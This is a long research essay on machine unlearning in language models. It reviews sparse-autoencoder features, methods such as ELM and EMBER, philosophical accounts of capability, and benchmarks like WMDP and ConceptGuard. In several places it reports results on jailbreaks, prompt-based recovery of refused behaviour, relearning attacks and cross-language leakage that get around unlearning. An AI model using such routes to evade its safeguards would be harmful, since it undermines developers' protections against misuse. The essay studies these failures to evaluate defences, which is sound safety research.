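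One obstacle is feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on training these dictionaries, gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The larger dictionary may then have no latent for punctuation in general, even if that was the feature the model used.

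Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for horror novelists and another for Stephen King. If the King latent's direction already includes what horror novelists have in common, the autoencoder can rebuild an activation about King with one latent instead of two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a proof that such an arrangement lowers the penalty without making the rebuilt activation worse. The latent for horror novelists then doesn't activate for King, so a developer who disables it will miss him.

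Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries converge on one set of units as they get larger. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2, then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller dictionary by adding information it lacked. One of them, for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Others mostly duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had, including some that combined several of its latents.

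The paper's example of latents combining features uses three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, are enough to represent them, and a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine latents, although they add no information.

They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents to see whether the latents had parts. The Einstein latent broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Fodor held that a concept matching a single word has no internal parts, but this latent seems to have several, one of which concerns spelling. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition is approximate. Still,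 a developer removing Einstein would have to decide whether to remove any of these parts too.

### Is the model unstable, or the tool?

Leask and colleagues leave open whether models have a basic set of units that some other method could find. More recent work makes it easier to tell what comes from the model and what comes from the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable latents harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

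The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but they weren't random, because together they covered much the same region of the model's activation space in every run. The researchers built an artificial case with known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane but differed in the features they identified within it. A developer might therefore be able to identify a region reliably without knowing which direction in it is the target.

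Few latents were stable in autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the stability of latents from the trained model reflects something about that model. But latents from the random model still scored high on an automated test of their written explanations. A latent with a convincing description may therefore correspond to nothing that the model has learned.

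Other results suggest that the autoencoder is a source of the instability. In the same study, 81% of latents were stable with an older type of autoencoder on the same activations, although it reconstructed those activations less accurately. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to penalties that consider each input separately, and reports less of both when training also rewards consistency across inputs. *Aligned Training* (2026) made dictionaries from different runs more alike by linking the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. None of these changes altered the language model, so much of the instability must come from how researchers build the dictionaries.

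That doesn't establish that models have basic units that a better tool would find. A model may itself merge features that usually occur together, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, and a dictionary that merges them would then describe the model correctly. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual test for absorption, which compares latents with a predictor trained on labelled examples, such as words grouped by their first letter. A latent fails this test by missing cases that people have labelled, which doesn't show that it misses a unit the model uses.

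Even the question of whether two latents are the same feature needs a rule of individuation. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare latents by their directions, by the inputs on which they are active, and by their effects on the model's output. They prove that the first two can come apart completely. Two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have unrelated directions and always be active together. When the output depends linearly on the activations, the three are related by

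$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho_{\text{activity}} \cdot \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

where $\rho_{\text{activity}}$ measures how far the latents are active together, and $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$ are their directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. Two unrelated directions can become identical after this step. A developer who deletes one latent because of its direction could then leave another with the same effect. For removal, effects seem the best of the three criteria, but they depend on which inputs and outputs the developer has chosen to measure.

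### Experts and novices

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, avoid dictionaries and use the model's own predictions to sort text. Their method, ELM, compares how likely a passage is after two prefixes. One attributes it to an expert on the target and the other to a novice. Text that becomes much more likely after the expert prefix presumably draws on knowledge of the target. ELM trains the model towards a new distribution:

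$$P_{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X) \left( \frac{P(X \mid \text{novice})}{P(X \mid \text{expert})} \right)^{\eta}$$

$\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose a word has a probability of 30% with no prefix, 40% after the expert prefix and 10% after the novice prefix. With $\eta = 1$, ELM multiplies 30% by 10/40 to get 7.5%, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The model also trains on a retain set, and small models get extra training to keep their answers fluent.

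The researchers used ELM to remove knowledge of biology that might be relevant to weapons from several models. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, Zephyr-7B fell from 64.4% to 29.7% and Qwen2.5-32B from 82.7% to 33.1%. Their scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by about two percentage points. On questions about Harry Potter, ELM lowered Llama 2's score from 66.4% to 38.3%, while the model Eldan and Russinovich released scored 58.6%. Linear predictors trained on Zephyr's activations could no longer recover the answers to the biology questions, although a nonlinear predictor might still have done so.

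The expert and novice prefixes mattered, since Zephyr still scored 57.9% on the biology test when the researchers replaced the new distribution with random values. But the prefixes didn't set the boundary alone. Without the retain set, Zephyr's general knowledge score fell to 23.6%, which is no better than guessing. As with the Challenger disaster, much of the effective boundary came from examples of what to keep. The developer also chose the texts to erase and the keywords in the prefixes. ELM still did some harm to subjects close to the target, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundary needs to be more precise.

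### Harry without Potter

EMBER, a method from June 2026, looks for the target in a model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model processes any context. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that earlier methods left these embeddings unchanged, making it easier for a model to relearn what had been removed.

The method starts with 300 sentences about the target and 300 general ones, all from Wikipedia. It collects the embeddings of their tokens and breaks them into shared directions, each of which can contribute to only 1% of the tokens. It keeps the directions that are much stronger in tokens found only in the sentences about the target, and a language model checks that those tokens fit the target. EMBER then edits the embedding $e_t$ of each affected token $t$:

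$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F_C} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

$F_C$ is the set of directions for the target, $z_i$ is one of them, and $Y_{i,t}$ is how much $z_i$ contributes to the token. Setting $\delta$ to 1 subtracts exactly that contribution, but the researchers often got better results by subtracting more.

The researchers removed 18 targets, one at a time, from two models. EMBER on its own reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on multiple-choice questions about the targets from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise of the same size to the same tokens reduced the score only to 76.9%, even after the researchers had tuned the noise's strength. EMBER's effect therefore depended on which directions it subtracted, as well as which tokens it edited.

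EMBER worked better alongside methods that change the model's later layers. In the table, CRISP trains the model to suppress latents from sparse autoencoders, and SNMF removes directions it finds by factorising the later layers' activity. The last column gives the score after further training on a few paragraphs about the target.

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Questions about the target | Questions on similar topics | Target after relearning |
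|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 22.8% | 78.0% | 70% |
| Representation misdirection and EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 35% |

The unedited model scored 92.4% on similar topics, so every combination did some damage there. When the model had to write its own answers, adding EMBER to CRISP or representation misdirection slightly raised its accuracy on questions about the target, but also preserved more of its knowledge of similar topics.

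The name "Harry" has many uses outside the Harry Potter novels, so the researchers checked whether the edits harmed those uses. After they erased Harry Potter from Gemma 2 with SNMF and EMBER, the model could still describe Prince Harry but didn't recognise a question about the novels' main character. Models handled words less well when they were more closely tied to the target. A Llama model with Valentine's Day erased could still describe the scent of a rose, but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

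EMBER edited some tokens that don't belong to its target, such as "prom" when removing ancient Rome and "internet" when removing the COVID-19 pandemic, because the method relies partly on which words happen to appear in its sentences. It also edits only English tokens, so the target may still be accessible through other languages.

The researchers then replaced their own method of finding directions with sparse autoencoders. For Harry Potter, EMBER had found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Voldemort. An existing autoencoder for Gemma, trained on activations from running text, instead found features for magic and witchcraft. Both came from the same model, but a rights holder would probably prefer to target the names, because that leaves other stories about witches alone. Autoencoders trained directly on the embeddings found features for more of the targets, but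 erased them much less effectively than EMBER did.

### What patients lose

If a model forgets Harry Potter but still remembers other fantasy novels, that does not necessarily show that the developer has found the part that stored Harry Potter. Neuropsychologists have debated this kind of inference for decades.

In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described patients who had survived herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. One of them, JBR, could identify about 90% of pictures of man-made objects but only 6% of pictures of living things. He could explain that a briefcase was a small case in which students carry papers, but he didn't know what a parrot was. Other patients have had worse knowledge of objects than of living things.

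A single patient like JBR might only show that living things are harder to identify. Two patients with opposite losses, called a double dissociation, rule out that explanation, because neither category can be the harder one for both. Many researchers took double dissociations as evidence that the brain handles the two categories in separate parts. But JBR's losses didn't closely match the division between living things and objects. He also had trouble with musical instruments, while his knowledge of body parts was relatively good. Warrington and Shallice suggested that the underlying division was between knowing how things look and knowing what they are for, which would mean that the division between living things and objects was only the researchers' way of describing the damage.

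David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) used an artificial network to test the inference. He and Shallice had trained the network to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings. Half the words were concrete, like "tart", and half were abstract, like "tact". No part of the network was reserved for either kind, but the concrete words had richer meanings, with about 18 features each compared with about five for the abstract ones.

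One group of connections led from spelling to meaning, and another formed a loop that corrected imprecise meanings. Damage to the first group harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, because the loop could repair concrete words from their many features. Severe damage to the loop had the opposite effect, because the processing of concrete words had come to depend on it. The network therefore showed a double dissociation even though every word used both groups of connections.

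Plaut also compared many cases of damage that were equal in size and location but destroyed different connections at random. The effects varied, and a few cases showed the reverse of the usual pattern. Someone who studied only two of these networks could have found a double dissociation and wrongly concluded that the damage was in different places.

Selective loss in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model had a separate part for the target. In the Llama experiments, editing either the embeddings or the later layers made the model worse at the target than at similar topics, so at most one of these edits could have changed the only place where the knowledge was stored. Selective loss also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Representation misdirection left Llama with 22.8% on the targets and 78.0% on similar topics, but training on a few paragraphs brought the target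 score back to 70%.

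## Identifying a capability, and where a dangerous skill begins

A dangerous skill is harder to identify than a fact. A developer can write a fact down, search the training data for it and look for matching activity inside the model. A skill is a capability, something a model can reliably do and not just something it happens to output, and a model could have learned every relevant fact without having the skill.

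### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He thought no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the difference with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner that this is a way they could swim too. The beginner correctly believes this but might still drown if thrown into the pool.

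Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, a swimmer knows that a certain way of swimming is a way for them to swim, and knows this in a practical form that the beginner lacks. Critics find the idea of a practical form obscure. Carlotta Pavese explains it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can carry out and specifies how to combine them.

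If skills are like programs, different skills can use the same operations. Removing those operations from a model will damage the other skills that use them. A developer could instead remove only the instructions for combining the operations, but the model would still have everything needed to write those instructions again.

Ryle also pointed out that people can partly know how to do something, whereas he thought that nobody can partly know a fact. If skills come in degrees, a developer removing one has to decide how much of it the model may keep.

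Know-how can also outlast the ability to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but can still teach skiing. A chatbot is in a similar position with laboratory work, which it can't physically do but can explain. For weapons, a model's ability to teach the work may matter more than its ability to do it.

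### What a model would do if it tried

On the conditional analysis of ability, which has a long history in philosophy, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted this to AI models, proposing that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks words based on the model's scores.

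They include trying because a model can give a right answer by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

A model counts as "trying" to add, even if it has no will, when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at adding. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model following the instruction to say "57" would give the same answer in both cases. Similarly, a model that had memorised a test's answers would do badly on new questions. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

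This analysis explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't remove its ability to carry them out. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training based on people's preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and leaves it just as likely to succeed when it does try. Their evidence is that suitable prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

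### Red sweets and missed putts

The best-known objection to conditional analyses comes from Keith Lehrer. He imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, so the conditional analysis implies that he can. But the aversion stops him from choosing to, and most people would say he can't.

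A model whose safety training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make it attempt the harmful task, would be in the same position. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and point to an amended analysis, on which someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to them and trying that action would bring the thing about. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that performs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proposal doesn't explain what makes an action practically available, which is close to what a theory of ability is supposed to explain.

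A developer can partly avoid this dispute by asking who could undo the aversion. As with any suppression, that depends on who has the weights.

Another objection concerns failure. A good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she was presumably able to sink it. Romy Jaster's "success view" handles such cases by requiring success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a paper on how models learn to reason, sets a similar standard. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task $q$ among a model's capabilities if

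$$P_\theta(q) \geq \delta$$

where $P_\theta(q)$ is the model's probability of solving the task within a computing budget. The threshold $\delta$ is there to exclude lucky guesses.

A threshold high enough to exclude lucky successes may be too high for a dangerous skill. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, and one success is enough for someone who can recognise a good answer.

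### The tennis player without a racquet

A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve right now. Similarly, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful output, even though the system as a whole can't produce it.

Packing a crystal glass in styrofoam stops it from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing "masks" the fragility, and a content filter masks a model's capability in the same way. They also imagine a glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it. A chatbot service that switched to a weaker model whenever someone asked about weapons would work rather like that glass. The original model keeps the capability whether the service uses a filter or switches to another model.

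Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal makeup, from wide ones, which also depend on their surroundings. Unlearning changes a model's weights, so it acts on narrow abilities. But people use models with search engines, uploaded documents and other software. For instance, the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lacked the narrow ability to answer questions about dangerous biology, but a prompt could supply the missing information.

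### One success, many capabilities

None of these analyses addresses the problem of grain, which is how to decide which capability to consider. Suppose a model correctly answers a multiple-choice question about how a virus enters a cell. It has succeeded at answering that question, answering questions about viruses, recalling scientific facts, reading English and doing biology. Its record of successes fits all of these descriptions, so the record doesn't determine which capability a developer should remove.

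More testing rules out some descriptions of what a model lost. If an unlearned model fails every question about viruses and passes every question about bacteria, "doing biology" is too broad. But "answering questions that contain the word 'virus'" still fits the results, and the Challenger experiments showed that unlearning can be tied to a string of letters.

Harding and Sharadin's test for trying doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on knowing which changes to a question are relevant to the capability. Whether translation is relevant, for example, depends on what the target is. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used negative preference optimisation to make a model forget potentially dangerous biology. The model produced nonsense when asked one of the test questions in English, but still gave the information when asked in Spanish.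 The unlearning therefore failed if the target was biology, but succeeded if it was only answering biology questions in English. Nobody would deliberately choose the narrower target, but testing only in English can't show which of the two was removed.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over a "slice", a group of test items that share certain conditions. This is better than equating a capability with a benchmark's name or a single result, since a model can fail one question because the wording was ambiguous or because software misread its answer. But the same items can be sliced by topic, language or difficulty, and each slicing yields different capabilities.

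This difficulty closely resembles what philosophers call the generality problem. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But any particular process belongs to many types, such as seeing, seeing at dusk and seeing a distant bird at dusk, and some of these are more reliable than others. Joshua Habgood-Coote has argued that the problem also affects theories that treat knowing how to do something as a kind of factual knowledge. In both settings, someone has to choose a type before measuring its reliability.

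### Is there a part to take out?

A dangerous skill might depend on knowledge that hardly anything else requires. A developer could then remove that knowledge and leave the model's knowledge of the rest of the subject nearly intact. Or the skill might consist entirely of harmless knowledge and abilities used together. Removing it would then damage those harmless parts or the model's general ability to combine them.

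Most real cases probably fall between the two, and where they fall depends on the subject. ELM, the expert-and-novice method, succeeded on potentially dangerous biology, which suggests that much of the tested knowledge was specialised. Computer security looks less separable, because defenders and attackers study the same weaknesses in the same programs.

The biology test used in that experiment is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between knowledge and the skill of using it. According to the paper, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

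So the test measures knowledge that the skill requires, which is sensible to remove if the goal is to prevent the skill. But the test can't show whether a model could use that knowledge. It also wouldn't show much about a skill whose parts are all in ordinary textbooks, since a model could keep those parts and still do badly on the specialised questions.

### Questions near the danger

Publishing a test of the most dangerous knowledge would spread it, so WMDP sorts knowledge into three levels and tests only the middle one. Green knowledge is general science, such as what mitochondria do. Yellow knowledge includes expert-level virology. Red knowledge would directly help someone carry out an attack. By removing yellow knowledge, a developer hopes to remove the red too, while keeping as much of the green as possible.

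Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with descriptions of how an attacker might use a model at different stages of a project, then looked for knowledge related to the dangerous information in one of three ways:

- A precursor comes earlier in the same line of work, so a model that loses it should lose much of what depends on it.
- A neighbour belongs to the same topic and is close to the dangerous information without being as sensitive.
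- A component is one of several things that an attacker would have to put together.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The developers removed sensitive material and anything covered by US export controls. They also favoured offensive over defensive knowledge, because a model that forgot biosafety procedures would be less useful to people trying to prevent accidents.

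The original paper describes 4,157 questions. The version in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers commonly pair the benchmark with MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, to check what knowledge a model has kept. MMLU covers far more than the subjects closely related to dangerous biology, so a model can lose a lot of useful virology without its score falling much.

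Some of the yellow questions look green. Liao and colleagues reproduce one about how a certain bacterial secretion system differs from similar structures, which is a reasonable question for a microbiology student. It is in the test because of the experts' judgement about what such knowledge leads to. That judgement may well be right, but a reader couldn't tell from the question alone.

### Lists and thresholds

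Governments have long restricted dangerous materials through export control lists, which name particular pathogens, chemicals and pieces of equipment. A list is easy to apply to a shipment, because an item is either on it or not, but it is less suited to text. A history of vaccination may mention a listed virus throughout and contain nothing useful to an attacker, while another text may describe a dangerous technique without naming any listed item. Developers' usage policies prohibit activities such as making biological weapons. This comes closer to the real concern, but whoever applies the policy must still decide what counts as helping.

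The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of chemicals, but its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical unless someone intends it for a permitted use. Chlorine isn't on the schedules, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but it is a chemical weapon if an army releases it to poison people. The definition evidently includes purpose because a list of substances could not identify every weapon.

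Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds in their safety frameworks by how much a model could help someone do harm. For biology, both treat helping to create new kinds of weapon as more serious than helping people with limited training to make known ones.

Such a threshold concerns what people can do with a model, which Harding and Sharadin distinguish from what the model can do. An inexperienced programmer might be able to write malicious software with the help of a model that couldn't write it unaided. Whether the model's help counts toward the threshold also depends on what the person already knows and could find elsewhere. An answer that helps a novice a great deal might not help a specialist at all. If a good textbook on the subject were published, the model would provide less additional help, even though its weights hadn't changed.

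A threshold is a good way to decide whether a model is too risky to release, but it gives developers little help in deciding what to remove. A developer who finds that novices get too much help from a model has measured the whole model together with its users, and still doesn't know which of the model's knowledge made the difference.

### Harmful and harmless uses of the same concept

Most unlearning tests take their forget and retain questions from different facts. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) instead pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept. Kale and Harris took harmful requests and answers from an existing dataset and used GPT-5 to label each with a concept, such as cybersecurity or disinformation. For each, GPT-5 also wrote a benign question and answer about the same concept. This produced 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts.

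The number of concepts depended on how broadly each one was defined. Kale and Harris had annotators merge narrow labels into broader ones, so that one way of attacking databases, for instance, became part of a wider concept. They also excluded concepts they considered inherently malicious. Two graduate students checked about 1,000 of the labels and largely agreed on which concepts had both good and bad uses.

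The researchers trained several models on both halves of the data, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. A language model scored the answers, and they calculated

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on benign questions} - \text{harmfulness on harmful questions}$$

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimisation, and UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget.

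| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
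| Trained on benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The best unlearning method achieved half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful half of the data. Gradient ascent removed the harmful behaviour, but also nearly everything else. With representation misdirection, separation improved with model size in one family, Qwen, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

How well harmful and benign uses separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. For all four methods, encryption was among the three best-separated concepts in Llama, and automation was among the three worst. In the smallest Qwen model, however, automation was among the three best for three of the methods. This difference is evidence against the idea that some concepts are inherently easy to separate into harmful and benign uses. But Kale and Harris ran each setting only once,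 so some of these rankings may be noise.

Writing style may have affected the scores too. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so a model could learn to recognize which of them wrote an answer instead of whether the use was harmful. The benchmark also covers harms like fraud more than it covers catastrophic harms.

A deeper difficulty is that a model may score well without having lost any capability. The refusal-trained model in the table separated the two uses better than any unlearning method did, but on Harding and Sharadin's analysis, it may simply have stopped trying. Kale and Harris say that this comparison doesn't test whether the capability is gone. If two requests differ only in the user's intention, a model that can answer the benign one may already have most of the knowledge the harmful one requires, and an attacker can phrase a harmful request as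 a benign one.

### Protecting what the benign questions use

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) describes a method meant to avoid damaging the benign half of such pairs. The method runs benign questions through a model, records its internal activity, and finds the directions that account for most of that activity. It then allows only weight changes that do not affect those directions.

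Let $V$ be a matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Suppose training would change a layer's weights by $\Delta W$. The method first multiplies this change by a projection $P^{\perp}$:

$$P^{\perp} = I - VV^{\top}, \qquad (\Delta W\,P^{\perp})\,h = 0 \;\text{ for every } h \text{ in the span of } V$$

If a benign question produces activity $h$ that lies entirely within the protected directions, the change does not affect how the layer processes it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, protecting 95% of the benign activity took an average of only 8% of the available dimensions, leaving most of them available for unlearning.

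The version that uses gradient ascent reduced harmful compliance in a small Qwen model from 22.5% to 3.9%, without reducing accuracy on the matching benign questions. In a small Gemma model, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. In a separate test, the unlearned Qwen model complied with 1.5% of direct requests, but with 15.8% of requests that followed a legitimate scientific example.

The equation's guarantee also limits Ronchetti's method, because it covers any activity within the protected directions, including activity that a harmful request produces. If a dangerous skill used only those directions, combined in some new way, the method couldn't affect it at that layer. The method therefore depends on harmful requests producing some activity outside the protected directions. The amount seems likely to vary between models, which might partly explain Gemma's weaker result.

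Ronchetti uses "boundary" in the method's name to refer to how the prompts were paired, not to a measured gap between harmful and benign activity. The directions in $V$ protect whatever the developer thought to include among the benign questions.

### Knowledge, bad language and everything else

A capability also differs from a tendency. Nearly every model that writes fluent English can write an insult, and a developer who wants to stop the insults is mostly concerned with how often the model writes them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested whether one unlearning method could handle both dangerous knowledge and toxic language, using four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

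The objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3% when applied to toxic language, while an objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%. The toxicity objective acts on several layers because the direction that best distinguished toxic text varied greatly between layers. O'Brien and colleagues had made a similar distinction for filtering.

On Llama, the researchers' own method for removing dangerous knowledge scored zero on their combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, while an earlier method scored 0.32, so the study doesn't show that every kind of target has its own best method. Still, a developer who calls a tendency a "capability" may choose the wrong tool to remove it.

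Liao and colleagues tried to make the scope of the target explicit. For a given unlearning task $\mathcal{T}$, they define the scope of a text $x$ as every text that expresses the same unit of knowledge:

$$[x]_{\mathcal{T}} = \{\tilde{x} : x \sim_{\mathcal{T}} \tilde{x}\}$$

This covers the Spanish translation that the earlier method missed. To teach a model the scope, a stronger model wrote examples that reason about why a question falls inside it and then give a suitable refusal. The first model was then trained on these examples, together with a form of gradient ascent.

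The definition requires the relation $\sim_{\mathcal{T}}$ to be an equivalence, so if $x$ matches $y$ and $y$ matches $z$, then $x$ must match $z$. Sameness of knowledge isn't obviously transitive in this way. One could change a school textbook's account of viruses a sentence at a time until it became a specialist paper. If each version expressed the same knowledge as the one before, the textbook would fall within the scope along with the paper. Someone has to decide where the knowledge stops being the same, and the formula leaves that point to be set by the task. In practice, much of the decision depends on the model that writes the reasoning.

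Teaching a model to reason about what it should have forgotten is also partly at odds with removing the concept. To recognise a question as dangerous virology, the model must keep some knowledge of what dangerous virology is. It could need much less knowledge for this than for answering the question, but the training still deliberately preserves part of the concept.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, avoid describing the dangerous skill at all. They list only what a model should keep and make it forget everything else. The model generates text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every word the same probability. At the same time, ordinary training on medical or mathematical questions preserves the chosen subject:

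$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$. Here $p_\theta$ is the model, $D_{\text{retain}}$ is the data to keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. If the final model's predictions for a question are close to uniform, the software replies with a fixed refusal.

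The researchers tested four small models with harmful questions, using 20 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safeguards). In a seven-billion-parameter model that kept only medicine, the attacks' success rate fell from 29.2% and 26.6% on two sets of questions to 0.3% and 0.2%, while the average score on four medical tests fell from 50.6% to 47.5%. With unlearning from 40,000 listed harmful examples, the attacks' success rate was above 40% on both sets.

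This works well where the problem of grain is hardest, since nobody has to anticipate every harmful question. Sasaki and colleagues say it suits general-purpose models less, because a developer must be able to define the abilities to keep. It also doesn't help when the dangerous material is part of the subject the developer wants to keep. A model that keeps medicine may keep the parts someone could misuse, and dividing medicine into safe and unsafe parts brings back the original difficulty.

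### Is a purpose enough to justify a boundary?

Every boundary in these experiments reflects someone's aims, which may not be a problem. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described what he called explication, in which people replace a vague concept with a more exact one that serves their purposes better. For example, everyday speakers used to count whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it lets them make more true generalizations about fish. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar enough to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as those requirements allow, but not that it be the one correct account of what people had meant all along.

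"Biology that could help someone make a weapon" is a good candidate for explication. WMDP replaces it with knowledge that a particular set of questions can test. A critic can fairly object that the questions leave out something dangerous, or include material that students need. These objections concern similarity and fruitfulness, and experts can investigate them without settling the dispute between atomists and holists. Such a boundary can be principled because there are reasons for it and evidence that would count against it. Explication can also justify SUITE's choice of facts about Steve Jobs's illness.

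Peter Strawson complained that replacing a concept doesn't answer questions about the original. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who wishes they understood the human heart. A person worried about biological weapons might make a similar complaint on hearing that a model now fails a multiple-choice test. That complaint is about how much evidence connects the test with the danger, so better evidence could answer it.

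The objection that the boundary changes with the purpose is harder to answer. A company that sells a homework helper can remove expert virology with little effect on its customers, but a vaccine laboratory would lose knowledge it needs. People who defend a computer network need much of the knowledge that attackers use, and the same person may test a network one day and attack one the next. Zoologists can share a concept of fish because they use it for much the same purposes, but a general-purpose model serves people with incompatible purposes, and changing its weights changes it for all of them.

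Li and colleagues propose giving most people the unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, have the original. Their proposal draws the boundary differently for different users, which makes sense while a company controls access. For a model with public weights, the developer has to choose one boundary for everyone. The developer can still have good reasons for that choice, but they will include a judgement about whose work matters less.

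## Verifying that the target is gone

The claim "Stephen King is gone from this model" has a different meaning under each definition of the target, and each meaning needs its own test.

| What sets the boundary | How to test for removal | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Ask about the target by name, alias, description and translation | The model may still state facts about the target without linking them to it |
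| Chosen inferences | Ask for every fact on the list, directly, in reverse and indirectly | Facts that nobody listed |
| Similarity to the old web | Compare the nearest neighbours of the target and of other words before and after | How much movement is enough |
| Logical consequence | Find out what the model still knows and check whether the target follows from it | Derivations that nobody found |
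| A retrained model | Try to tell the unlearned model from one trained without the documents | Anything the remaining documents also teach |
| Internal features | Look for the target in the model's activations | Knowledge stored in some other form |
| Task success | Set the task and make sure the model is trying | Prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of |

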